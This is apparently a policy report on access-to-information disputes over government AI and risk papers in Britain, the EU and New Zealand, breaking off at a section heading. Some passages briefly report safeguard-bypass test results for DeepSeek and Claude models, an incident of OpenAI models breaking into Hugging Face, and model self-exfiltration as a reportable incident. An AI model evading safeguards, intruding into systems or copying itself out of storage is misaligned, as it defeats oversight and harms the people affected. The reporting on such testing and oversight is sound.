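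1. The two documents were the same ones that the earlier panel had read. They fell within the later dates only because the IPO had saved new electronic copies. The tribunal did not have to follow the earlier ruling but thought consistency desirable. It still went through the arguments in full, because the request covered the weeks just before the government changed its mind.
2. Release would be likely to damage Britain's relations with other countries, which expect trade talks to stay confidential. The tribunal applied the lower of the two thresholds for harm, a real and significant risk.
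3. In favour of release, the plan had been particularly controversial and the public had a clear interest in how officials had developed it. But that interest would have been stronger while the plan was alive and scrutiny "could have influenced the outcome". The IPO had also released other papers.
4. Against release, a loss of trust would make other governments less candid in negotiations. They might also publish British information while talks were still going on.
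5. The tribunal gave the harm to negotiations more weight, and the documents stayed closed.

Timing probably did not decide this case, because other governments would have objected at least as strongly in 2022. The reasoning in the third step matters more for papers whose release would do less harm, since a small reduction in the public interest could then change the decision.

Stead also complained that in the earlier dispute the IPO had raised the foreign relations exemption late. The tribunal replied that a public body may rely on a new exemption at any stage of the proceedings. A requester who defeats one exemption can therefore face another and lose more time.

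### Too early, then too late

Under section 35, the cases for and against releasing a policy paper are usually both strongest while the policy is undecided, because officials most need privacy then and the public has most to gain from seeing their analysis. If the government later drops the policy, both cases weaken. A department can therefore argue before the decision that release would disrupt its work, and afterwards that the subject no longer matters much. Both arguments can be reasonable, and together they could keep the same paper closed throughout. A requester's best chance may come just after the government makes a decision it means to carry out, but by then readers can only ask ministers to reverse it.

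Stead's request shows how little time there can be. The plan lasted 218 days from announcement to withdrawal, while the Commissioner's order came 260 days after Stead's original request. Someone who had asked for the papers on the day of the announcement, and waited as long, would have won about six weeks after Freeman dropped the plan. But the order came only 190 days after the final wording of 29 July, so a precise request made on the day of the announcement might just have succeeded, four weeks before the withdrawal, provided that the IPO did not appeal.

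An appeal does not improve the requester's position either. The tribunal weighs the public interest as it stood when the public body replied, which for Stead's first request was 21 August 2024. In December 2024 the new government opened another consultation on mining copyright works, this time with a right for owners to opt out. This made the 2022 analysis useful again, but the tribunal that ruled in October 2025 was weighing the public interest as it stood before the consultation began. The consultation closed on 25 February 2025, three weeks after the Commissioner's order, so respondents had little or no time to use the papers.

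A requester who wants later events to count must make a new request, and by then the policy may be under development again. On 16 February 2026 the ICO (2026) let the IPO withhold papers containing the same phrase under section 35, a year after ordering the release of others. Its summary does not give the period the request covered. If the papers came from a newer round of policy-making, that may explain the difference, because they would have a stronger claim to protection than papers on the abandoned plan.

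### An evaluation of tools already in use

The Home Office uses two AI tools in handling asylum claims. One summarises the transcripts of applicants' interviews, and the other searches and summarises official information about the countries they come from. In April 2025 the department published a short account of its pilots, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*. When someone asked for more information about the evaluation, the department refused, and on 8 June 2026 the ICO (2026) decided that it could rely on the exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence.

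Caseworkers across the system were using both tools by then. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) dates the full rollout of the search tool to July 2025 and that of the summarising tool to April 2026. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights and wants both tools suspended. The briefing reports that in the pilots, 9 per cent of the summaries were too flawed to use and 23 per cent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the results.

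These published figures are useful, but the remaining records could matter more to an applicant. In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Alex Norris said participants in the test and comparison groups had to log information for each case. These logs might show whether a flawed summary left out an account of torture or only got a date wrong, and how often caseworkers noticed such errors.

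The Home Office also declined to give the campaign group Foxglove its assessment of how the summarising tool affects different groups of people, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. Alsherif and Deen add that the department has published no data protection assessment for either tool and has refused to disclose the instructions it gives the summarising tool.

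Section 35 is an odd basis for withholding an evaluation of tools in daily use. The Home Office could reply that it was still deciding whether to adopt the summarising tool until April 2026. Whether that reply holds depends on when it refused the request, because the Commissioner judges the public interest balance at that date, which the ICO's summary does not give. If the refusal came before the rollouts, the decision was conventional, but the evaluation would still have been withheld during the months when critics could have used it to argue against adopting the tools.

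A new request would stand a better chance, because the rollouts have been decided and section 35 no longer covers the statistics behind them. Section 41 could still cover anything an outside supplier or evaluator provided in confidence.

Oddly, the IPO had to release analysis of a plan that never took effect, while the Home Office could withhold its evaluation of tools that shape what caseworkers read about real applicants. The Home Office had published a summary, but a summary written by the department that wants to use the tools cannot replace the evidence.

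### The rise in refusals under section 35

British departments' use of section 35 rose by 46 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Guido Fawkes (2026), a right-wing political website campaigning to protect the Act, reported the increase, citing the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), published in April.

Part of the rise reflects more requests. *Asking for more* (2026) reports that requests to departments grew by 21 per cent, from 38,536 to 46,545, so section 35 refusals grew by about a fifth relative to requests. Requests to the wider group of bodies that the Cabinet Office monitors, which includes regulators and the National Archives, rose by 14 per cent, from 83,041 to 94,526, according to *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026). Relative to that total, section 35 refusals would have grown by a little over a quarter.

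The figures for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, changed more sharply. The share of requests in which it withheld information rose from 31.7 to 47.3 per cent, and its use of section 35 appears from the website's tables to have risen from 33 cases to 143. Its refusals on cost grounds seem to have risen from 46 to 244, which suggests that many requests were broad. *Asking for more* suggests that chatbots contributed to the overall increase. More people may also have been asking about undecided questions, such as AI and copyright, to which the exemption properly applies. The counts cannot distinguish these explanations from greater secrecy in the department, and they do not show how many refusals the Commissioner would have upheld.

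The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) for January to March also omit some of the most relevant cases, including refusals by the IPO, which they list as an unmonitored body. The monitored bodies answered 89 per cent of requests on time that quarter, but that figure includes answers sent within a permitted extension that a body had given itself to weigh the public interest.

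People who ask for policy papers are especially likely to face such an extension, because section 35 requires a public-interest test. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the government's access statistics, was failing to follow the official code on handling requests. The ICO's *Cabinet Office practice recommendation* criticised it for taking too long over the test. Of the 161 complaints about the department that the ICO closed between February 2024 and January 2025, 85 involved the test.

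### The stricter European rule for legislation

EU law treats the papers behind legislation differently. In 2018, in a case brought by the environmental group ClientEarth, the Court of Justice held that impact assessments are legislative documents, and so are the opinions of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The board is an independent body within the European Commission that checks the quality of impact assessments before the Commission proposes a law. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, issued in June 2026, explains the consequences of that ruling and of later ones:

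- A controversial subject is not enough to justify a refusal.
- An institution that fears outside pressure needs "tangible evidence" of a foreseeable risk that the pressure would substantially affect its decision.
- The public can understand that a provisional document may change.
- Citizens exercise a democratic right when they comment on the Commission's options before it makes a proposal.

In Britain, a department has a stronger claim to keep its papers private while a policy is still being developed. Under the last principle, the public also has a stronger claim to see the papers on an EU law while it is being prepared, because people can still influence the result.

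The decision that sets out these rules concerned transport, but it shows how well they work in practice. In 2021 the Commission announced a law on digital platforms for planning and booking journeys. In 2023 the board gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion, and the Commission began to rewrite it. A company asked for the opinion in March 2025. The Commission refused and confirmed its refusal in December, saying that the initiative was sensitive and that the opinion was out of date and would confuse people. It also cited a letter that a railway association had sent directly to the board's chair as evidence of outside pressure.

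The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had her staff read the opinion and found nothing especially sensitive in it. She accepted that the pressure was real but said the Commission had not explained why releasing the opinion would increase it. The argument about confusion had some merit, since the Commission had replaced much of the analysis by then. She answered that the old opinion would have let people check how the Commission was dealing with the board's criticisms. She called the refusal maladministration.

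It made no practical difference, because in May 2026 the Commission had published its proposals along with a document that reproduced the board's opinion. She therefore made no recommendation, but she acknowledged that the company might no longer be able to use the information to make its views known before the proposal, as it had intended.

### Papers on the AI code of practice

Much of the EU's policy on advanced AI is made outside legislation. The AI Act sets out what developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must achieve, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Independent chairs led the drafting of the code, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Because the code does not bind member states as a law does, the strict rule for legislative documents probably does not cover its drafts or the comments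 on them.

On 5 December 2025 a researcher asked the Commission who had taken part and what they had said about assessing systemic risk, the danger that a very capable model could cause large-scale harm. The legal deadline was 8 January. The Commission extended it to 29 January, the most the law allows, and missed that deadline. Its first substantive reply, on 10 February, asked him to explain the purpose of his request and limit it to 15 documents.

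The law does not require applicants to give reasons, but it lets an institution seek a "fair solution" when someone asks for a very large number of documents, and this was a large request. The Commission's list included about 1,000 feedback forms on successive drafts and 427 submissions to an earlier consultation. Officials would have had to check each for personal data and trade secrets. But 15 documents would have been about one in a hundred, too few to compare what developers and independent experts had asked for. The researcher replied that the law set no such limit, and offered to narrow the request to the chapter on safety and security.

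The Commission then sent three batches totalling 17 files, including its covering letters. One file can hold many submissions, so the count does not show how much of the material he received. The batches came too late to affect the code, which developers had been able to adopt since the previous summer. They could still help people judge whether the final text had followed the developers' objections more closely than the safety researchers' advice, which would matter when the Commission revises the code.

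### A proposal with no impact assessment to request

The strict rule should apply fully to changes in the AI Act itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to take effect from August 2026. It published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. The document set out officials' reasoning and the savings they expected for businesses. An impact assessment would have compared the proposal with alternatives, including leaving the timetable alone, and gone to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. Because there was no assessment, there was no board opinion to request.

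The Commission had some reason to hurry, because companies needed to know before August whether the rules would apply to them. It can skip an impact assessment in urgent cases if it justifies doing so. However, readers would expect a comparison of options to include the harm that the safety rules would have prevented during the delay, which estimates of business savings leave out. Someone could still ask for the officials' notes and for companies' letters about the delay. If the Commission took as long over them as it did over the board's transport opinion, the final answer would have come in August 2026, when the original rules were due to apply.

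The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March, *Public access to documents* (2026), regrets that the Commission presented several proposals without an impact assessment or a properly justified exception, but does not name the AI Act. It asks that all future proposals come with a full assessment and that the Commission disclose how it chooses whom to consult. Parliament and the Council can obtain some of this evidence by refusing to pass a law until they have it, a power that ordinary requesters lack.

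### Where the time goes

The cases compare as follows, counting from the date of each request where it is public:

| Case | The public body's own answer | Later ruling or release | State of the policy when the request arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Stead, copyright papers from 2021–22 | 3 months, after two changes of wording | ICO order after 8½ months; tribunal ruling after 17 months | The government had dropped the plan over 15 months earlier |
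| UK: Stead, papers from December 2022 to February 2023 | 4 weeks; confirmed after 2 months | ICO ruling after 4 months; tribunal ruling after 13½ months | Dropped over 2 years earlier |
| UK: evaluation of asylum tools | Refused; date not public | ICO ruling about 2 months after the second tool's full rollout | Unclear |
| EU: AI code of practice | 2 months, to a proposal to narrow the request | Three batches of files followed | The code had been final for 5 months |
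| EU: scrutiny board's transport opinion | 9 months to a final refusal | Published after 14 months; Ombudsman's finding after 15 | The Commission was still rewriting its analysis |

Only the company seeking the transport opinion clearly made its request while the policy was still undecided. Stead and the AI researcher were studying decisions that governments had already made, so a year's delay was mostly an inconvenience. Historians and auditors can work with late papers, but someone who wants to correct an error in a risk assessment needs the papers before ministers act on it.

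The IPO answered Stead's second request in four weeks, and his appeals took most of the remaining time. At the Commission, nine months passed before anyone independent looked at the transport file. The Ombudsman then took about two months, which was quick for her office. Its inquiries into access requests averaged 104 working days in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* (2026).

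The transport file was not unusual. The Commission missed the legal deadline in 85 per cent of the cases reviewed for Parliament's resolution, and in 60 per cent the delay exceeded 60 working days. The Brussels Times quotes Anjinho as saying that 70 per cent of her inquiries into the Commission's handling of access requests concern delay. A Commission spokesperson told the paper that it receives "a colossal number of requests" and replies as quickly as its resources allow. The Commission received 6,938 initial requests in 2024, less than a fifth of the number that British departments received. However, a single request to the Commission can cover more than a thousand documents, as the one about the code did.

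In a resolution, the European Parliament points out that an institution faces no penalty for missing the 15-day deadline. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, cannot order an institution to release documents, and going to court is slow and expensive. The resolution calls for sanctions, but it does not bind the Commission, which in 2025 withdrew its long-stalled proposals to revise the access law. Anjinho would like a more modern law, but she warns that reopening the present one could lead to a more restrictive one. She has said she will consider opening an inquiry on her own initiative if the Commission's record does not improve by the end of 2026.

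## Does withholding government risk assessments weaken scrutiny of AI risk?

A risk assessment published in time helps the public check the government's judgement only if it states the harm officials considered, the evidence they used, the probability and severity they assigned, the threshold at which they would act, and the risk they accepted. Governments have published descriptions of AI harms and some test results, but very little about thresholds or accepted risk.

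### What a reader needs

Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that, within a year, criminals using a new AI model will stop payments at several small banks, at a cost of £400 million. The expected loss is £20 million. Making the developer monitor the model's users more closely would cost £6 million and cut the chance to 2 per cent, which lowers the expected loss to £8 million. Officials recommend the measure because it reduces the expected loss by £12 million, twice what it costs, and they accept the remaining 2 per cent risk.

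| Element | In this example | Could the government publish it safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Criminals stop payments at several small banks | Yes, unless the scenario reveals a new method of attack |
| Evidence | Tests of how far the model gets in a simulated break-in, and records of past attacks | In part: the scores and the way officials ran the tests, but not working attack code, current test questions or intelligence sources |
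| Probability and severity | 5 per cent a year; £400 million | Usually, because neither figure explains how to carry out the attack |
| Threshold | Act when a measure costs less than the loss it prevents | Usually, unless a developer could use it to keep a dangerous model just below the limit |
| Accepted risk | 2 per cent a year with monitoring | Yes, without the names of the most exposed banks |

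An outsider who knew banking might show that the attack would cause losses of only £100 million. The measure would then cost £6 million and prevent only £3 million of losses, so officials should drop it. A security researcher might instead show that the tests had understated the model's abilities, which would support a stricter measure. Neither could make their case if the government published only the words "medium risk". That label could also describe both a 20 per cent chance of losing £100 million and a 0.2 per cent chance of losing £10 billion. The expected loss is £20 million in each case, but many people would want more protection against the £10 billion loss.

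The evidence is the hardest part of a risk assessment to publish. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, describes trustworthy model tests as having large enough samples, disclosed conditions, and results that others can reproduce. A government could publish the sample size and conditions of nearly any test, but outsiders could repeat a test only if the government released its questions. Questions on biological weapons would be among the last it released.

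The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of independent experts, said that biological and chemical risk is hard to assess because "much of the relevant research is classified", according to Professional Security. It also noted that developers often decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. If a government has left that decision to developers, it may not have set a risk threshold, and the public could not tell whether it had set one without disclosing it.

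### What governments publish about AI risk

Britain keeps its National Security Risk Assessment classified and publishes an external version for businesses and voluntary groups that prepare for emergencies. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) reported that it has seven new risks and that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. The new scenarios include attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

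AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. In that edition, officials placed each acute risk, such as a flood or a cyberattack, on a grid with five bands of likelihood and five of impact. They classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and left chronic risks off the grid. Readers could therefore find a rating for a cyberattack but not for AI, and could not tell how much AI had added to the cyberattack rating. The bands were also wide. One covered likelihoods from 5 to 25 per cent, which would put the expected cost of a £400 million loss anywhere between £20 million and £100 million, so a reader could not tell whether a £50 million safeguard was worth buying.

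The government has a more detailed document, the AI Risk Register, which officials in the technology department set up in 2023. Ministers promised to start publishing it in spring 2024, according to a written answer to an MP reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2024). The MP had asked how many risks the register contained, but the minister gave no number. A new government took office that July, and in December it told the House of Lords only that it was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

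In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis confirmed that the register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. He did not say how likely officials thought these scenarios were, or whether outsiders would ever be able to read them. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that five months later the government abolished the technology department and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office. Anyone requesting the register may therefore first have to find out who holds it.

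Parts of the register should probably stay secret, since it also covers defence and national security, and a ranked list of scenarios for which the country is unprepared would interest an attacker. But officials can turn the same kind of material into a public document. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) applies techniques from the classified national assessment to infectious diseases and other health threats over five years. AI risks are harder to assess because analysts have long records of epidemics but almost none of AI disasters. The probabilities for AI are therefore less reliable, which makes outside criticism of them more useful.

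Ministers were more open in October 2023, when they published several papers on AI risk just before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. One of them, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, drew on the intelligence agencies to assess AI that produces content such as text and images. According to the paper, generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, and digital harms such as cyberattacks and fraud would probably be the most likely and most serious. Anyone can now compare those forecasts with what happened. However, the paper expressed likelihood in words and did not state what level of risk would lead the government to act.

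The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has since published a similar forecast running to 2027. In *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, it said AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of about 95 per cent or more, so readers can tell how likely the centre thought this was.

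Test results are the most detailed material that governments publish. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, published a report on trends based on tests of more than 30 models. It found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It also warned that unintended behaviour by AI systems could, at worst, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Members of the House of Lords have since quoted that warning in debate, according to Westminster Brief, and one used it to press a minister on the government's approach to regulation. The published warning helped them demand an answer, but it gave no probability, so they had no basis for asking whether the government's response was proportionate.

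The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders could run similar tests.

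Governments disclose less about the tests they run, with developers' agreement, before a model is released. The developer usually receives the detailed findings, and the public may see only what the developer includes in its safety report. Governments can still publish the results, as the British and American institutes jointly did in November 2024 for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their report included the finding that publicly known techniques could routinely get round the model's safeguards. Outsiders may never see how any model scored on the classified benchmark in the American framework.

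Even Parliament sometimes has to ask for the government's view. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask how the government assessed the implications for Britain of the July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The committee could read OpenAI's report on the incident but did not yet have the government's assessment.

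### X's risk report and the EU's files on AI

Governments also hold risk assessments that companies have written. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess each year how their services might spread illegal content, harm children or distort elections. The platforms send a report of the assessment to the European Commission and must publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit, but they may remove confidential passages.

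The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* describes a journalist's request in September 2023 for the first report by X, formerly Twitter. The Commission refused in November, citing the need to protect X's commercial interests. It refused again in June 2024, and by then it was investigating X. It argued that it could presume disclosure would harm the investigation and the company, and so did not need to examine the report for passages it could release. EU courts have accepted such presumptions for files on mergers, state aid and fraud investigations. The Commission had read the report as a regulator, since it relied on it to open the investigation.

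X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed, and the journalist complained that key parts were missing. A year later, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, recommended that the Commission examine the whole report, including the passages X had removed, but the Commission refused. The Ombudsman closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration. By then, 31 months after his request, the journalist still had only the redacted version.

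The Commission had argued that platforms would cooperate less if it released what they sent. Anjinho replied that the law requires them to cooperate and lets the Commission fine them if they do not. The Commission also objected that, if X did not reply to a consultation, officials would have to judge for themselves which passages were sensitive. Anjinho answered that, by this reasoning, they could never release a document written by an outsider. The Commission's own rules support her, since under them officials must decide for themselves if an outside author does not reply in time (European Commission, 2024).

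The Commission described the interest in checking X's compliance as private. Anjinho thought it was clearly public, and increasingly important because companies are developing AI tools so quickly. The Commission's strongest argument was that it needed to protect an ongoing investigation. But X already knew what was in its own report, so releasing it would not have warned X of anything. At most, release could have put more public pressure on the Commission and the auditors.

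The same dispute could arise over AI models. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice must send the Commission's AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models and tell it about serious incidents. For example, if a cybersecurity breach involves a model copying itself out of secure storage, they must tell the office within five days. They have to publish only a summary of the risk report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

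Anjinho's reasoning applies only partly to these files. She relied heavily on the platforms' duty to publish their reports. The AI Act imposes no equivalent duty on developers, and it applies confidentiality rules to the documents they supply, so the Commission would have a better case for presuming secrecy than it had with X. But the Commission can also fine AI developers and consult them before releasing their documents, and the public has at least as strong an interest in the risks of their models. The Commission would still have to explain why every page was sensitive, including pages that matched the published summary.

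The Commission's practice suggests that it would try. According to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the December 2024 rules presume that files on Digital Services Act proceedings are confidential, although no court had approved this. The group also reports internal guidance that lets officials refuse whole categories of investigation files where the courts have "not (yet)" approved a presumption. Proceedings count as open until nobody can challenge the outcome in court, which could take years. An applicant can overcome the presumption by showing an overriding public interest, but has to do so without seeing the document.

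A new regulation on the Commission's proceedings against AI developers took effect on 10 August 2026. It covers access to the case file and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). In other fields, EU courts have relied on special rules about who may see a file to let the Commission close it to everyone else. If they did the same for AI, the public would lose more than the journalist did, since no law would force the developer to publish even a redacted report. The code requires each developer to define its criteria for accepting a risk, and outsiders might know those criteria only from the developer's own summary.

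### The reactor study of 1965

Governments have withheld assessments of other technologies, and some have since been released. In March 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident that scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory could imagine at a large reactor. It estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in damage, though the scientists thought one extremely unlikely. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for accidents.

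By 1964 companies were planning much larger reactors, and Congress was preparing to renew the Price-Anderson Act. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Brookhaven to update its 1957 study of reactor accidents. The new estimates were as high as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, and the commission did not publish them. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the consequences could be greater than the 1957 study had estimated, but did not give the new totals. Congress renewed the Act that year. The commission released the papers only in 1973, under pressure from critics using the Freedom of Information Act.

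Officials had a reasonable objection to publishing the totals. The scientists had assumed that the reactor's safety systems failed in unfavourable weather, but they could not say how likely this was, and they had not finished a final report. But officials had also worried about the effect on public opinion and the industry. They could have published the figures with a warning that nobody knew the probability. Legislators would then have known that they were limiting the industry's liability without an estimate of how often the limit might matter.

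The effect of the release is hard to judge. In 1972, before the papers came out, the agency commissioned a new study under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the missing probabilities. Congress voted in 1974 to abolish the agency and separate regulation from promotion, but by then other disputes over reactor safety had damaged the agency's reputation.

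The Rasmussen study is better evidence that openness can correct errors. The agency published a draft in August 1974, and a group from the American Physical Society found that it greatly underestimated the cancers that would appear years after an accident. The study team then revised its figures. In 1978 another panel found that the study had understated the uncertainty of its results, and in January 1979 the new nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Reviewers could make these criticisms because the study included its methods along with its totals.

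### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local authorities and other bodies spent three days rehearsing the response to a severe flu pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 people died. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, concluded in its 2017 report that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a pandemic of that severity. The agency listed 22 lessons and was particularly concerned about whether social care could take the patients hospitals would need to discharge.

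The chief medical officer talked about the exercise in public within weeks, but the report stayed unpublished until the Covid pandemic. *The Guardian* published a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government released the report on 20 October, after Moosa Qureshi, a health service doctor, pursued an access request for it.

By then thousands of people had died in care homes. The release came too late to change the response to the first wave, but it gave bereaved families, journalists and the later public inquiry a dated list of warnings to compare with the government's actions. The National Audit Office found that by June 2020 officials considered work on only eight of the 22 lessons complete. In 2024 the inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every such exercise, unless national security prevented it.

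If the report had come out in 2017, care home operators could have pressed ministers on the shortage of places, which might have helped. But publication did not correct another serious mistake. The inquiry's main criticism was that Britain had prepared for flu and neglected other diseases, and this was visible in the public National Risk Register. The 2017 edition put deaths from a new infectious disease at up to 100, against as many as 750,000 from pandemic flu. The assumption that other diseases were a much smaller threat may have survived because the register gave these figures without the reasoning behind them, or because few people read it.

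### How far the cases can be generalised

Both cases are famous because the withheld analysis was alarming and the government came to look negligent. Secret assessments that led to sensible decisions rarely attract a lawsuit or an inquiry. Suppose a government withholds 100 risk assessments, acts well on 90 and mishandles ten. If journalists and inquiries uncover five of the mishandled ones and two of the others, the government will have mishandled 71 per cent of the cases the public knows about, compared with 10 per cent of all 100.

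Cygnus itself shows that confidential analysis can be useful. After the exercise, officials drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic. Ministers used the draft as a starting point for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. Such work gets less attention than the lessons officials neglected.

The sample could also be biased in the other direction. Inquiries follow disasters, so an ignored warning about AI may be in a file that no journalist has a reason to request. An auditor could avoid both biases by drawing old risk assessments at random and grading them before learning how events turned out. Comparing published and unpublished assessments of similar risks would then show whether publication had improved them. Nobody appears to have done this for AI, and the files may be too recent for this.

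The cases are better evidence of how secrecy weakens scrutiny than of how often it does. In 1965 a congressional committee renewed a law without the relevant estimates, and in 2017 people who ran care homes could not read a warning about their own sector. The complaint in the International AI Safety Report is evidence of the same problem in AI. It does not depend on a scandal, because the experts were describing a current obstacle to their own work. These experts may also be better able to use what governments release than the register's readers were in 2017, since specialists outside government already study AI models.

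### Could publication make the assessments blander?

Officials may remove numbers from a risk assessment or soften its conclusions if they know the public will read it, and the research on frankness does not rule this out. But the AI Security Institute used the word "catastrophic" in a report that it knew journalists would read. Its staff test models but do not decide whether a company may release them, so they have less reason than a minister's advisers to make a decision look safe.

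The executive summary of the Rasmussen study likened the danger to the public from 100 reactors to the danger from meteorites. The 1978 panel called the summary a poor description of the full report and said that people had misused it in arguments about nuclear risk. The panel could judge the summary because it had both texts. If a government published only a summary of its AI risk register, readers would have the version most likely to reassure them and nothing to check it against.

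Keeping a frank version for ministers and a shorter one for the public protects candour, but the two can come to differ. In Britain, legislators with security clearance could compare the classified national assessment with the public register. They could count the harms officials had left out and the ratings they had changed, then publish the totals without revealing any scenario. There would be less reason to worry that the public version was bland if security explained nearly all the differences, but readers would have reason to distrust it if its ratings were consistently lower.

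Publishing probabilities also makes softened assessments easier to detect. If an agency uses "almost certainly" in 100 forecasts, about 95 should come true. If only 70 do, it has been overstating its confidence. An agency has been too reassuring if events it calls unlikely keep happening. This scoring works for frequent events, such as whether a new model will pass a particular hacking test by June. It is little use for a harm with a one in 200 chance each year, because forecasters would need centuries of results. For the rarest and worst harms, outsiders have to judge the evidence and reasoning directly.

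## Rules that release some records, or release them later

A risk assessment can be useful to outsiders even if the government publishes only part of it, or publishes it a few weeks after the decision. Several governments have rules that release whole classes of records in these ways, so nobody has to win an access dispute first. Other arrangements let a neutral person read the records that stay closed. All of them are compromises between people who want analysis published, people who want officials to advise in private, and people who want dangerous findings kept secret.

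### New Zealand's rule for Cabinet papers

In New Zealand, the Cabinet Office circular *Proactive Release of Cabinet Material* (2023) requires departments to publish Cabinet papers, their attachments and the minutes within 30 business days of Cabinet's final decision. In each paper, the minister must state whether he or she intends to publish it and explain any refusal or delay. Officials then check for anything the country's access law would protect, and the minister approves the release. Ministers may withhold material because of national security, foreign relations or commercial sensitivity. They may also delay publication, for example until a planned announcement or while advice is still under consideration.

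The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) has published two Cabinet papers on AI policy under the rule. The first, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed that New Zealand rely on existing laws rather than a standalone AI Act. A Cabinet committee agreed on 26 June 2024, and the paper's cover sheet gives 25 July as the publication date. The second, *Going for Growth* (2025), sought approval for the country's first AI strategy. Cabinet's minute is dated 30 June 2025. The strategy came out on 8 July and the paper on 7 August, one business day before the deadline.

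Officials did not black out anything in the 2025 paper, according to its cover sheet. The 2024 paper has no visible deletions either, although nobody chose between "YES" and "NO" in the box on redactions.

The published text includes reasons a government might prefer to leave out of an announcement. Shane Reti, then the science minister, told his colleagues that New Zealand was the only OECD country without an AI strategy, and that this was hurting its position in international rankings. He also said that many of the outsiders his officials consulted wanted more direct government intervention.

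The papers also let readers follow one objection for a year. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, an independent regulator, agreed that the country did not yet need an AI law but warned that work on how existing rules applied to AI would take too long. The minute that MBIE published with the paper recorded his concerns and included a line that agencies "may consider" the question. In the 2025 paper he wrote that he was "yet to see work analysing" where existing regulation worked well or had gaps. Australia's government also relied on existing laws, but Australians learned how officials had prepared the evidence for that position only because someone requested the emails.

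Both papers stated that the minister intended to publish them, and the Commissioner still criticised the government in them. This is some evidence against a chilling effect. But he is independent of ministers and may have welcomed the publicity, so his conduct is weak evidence of how an analyst inside the ministry would behave.

Neither paper gives a costed comparison of the options that ministers rejected. New Zealand requires an impact analysis for proposals to change regulation, but both papers state that the requirement did not apply. The 2025 paper explains that this was because it proposed no regulatory changes. A government that decides against regulating AI can therefore comply fully with the release rule without publishing the comparison that outsiders most need.

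The rule also leaves out most of what officials wrote. Ministers may publish "key advice papers", the briefs that asked for their decisions, but they do not have to. Some briefs come out, such as the Public Service Commission's *Supporting AI uptake in the public service* (2024), which sets out officials' "initial thinking". MBIE's *Science, Innovation and Technology* lists briefings to the minister by number and date, with some titles replaced by a phrase such as "Confidential advice to Government". Readers can still see that such a briefing exists and request it by number.

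Drafts also have to be requested. On 14 July 2025 Andrew Lensen asked for every draft of the AI strategy and for the feedback that had shaped it. In September, MBIE (2025) released in full the two drafts it had shared most widely, from April and May. It said that reviewing all the correspondence would take too much work, and gave him a summary of the feedback, which was dated 19 August, five weeks after his request. It also released comments from an industry forum and its Māori panel, with their consent. Lensen could compare the two drafts with the final text, but for most of the feedback he had only the ministry's own summary.

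### How well the rule works

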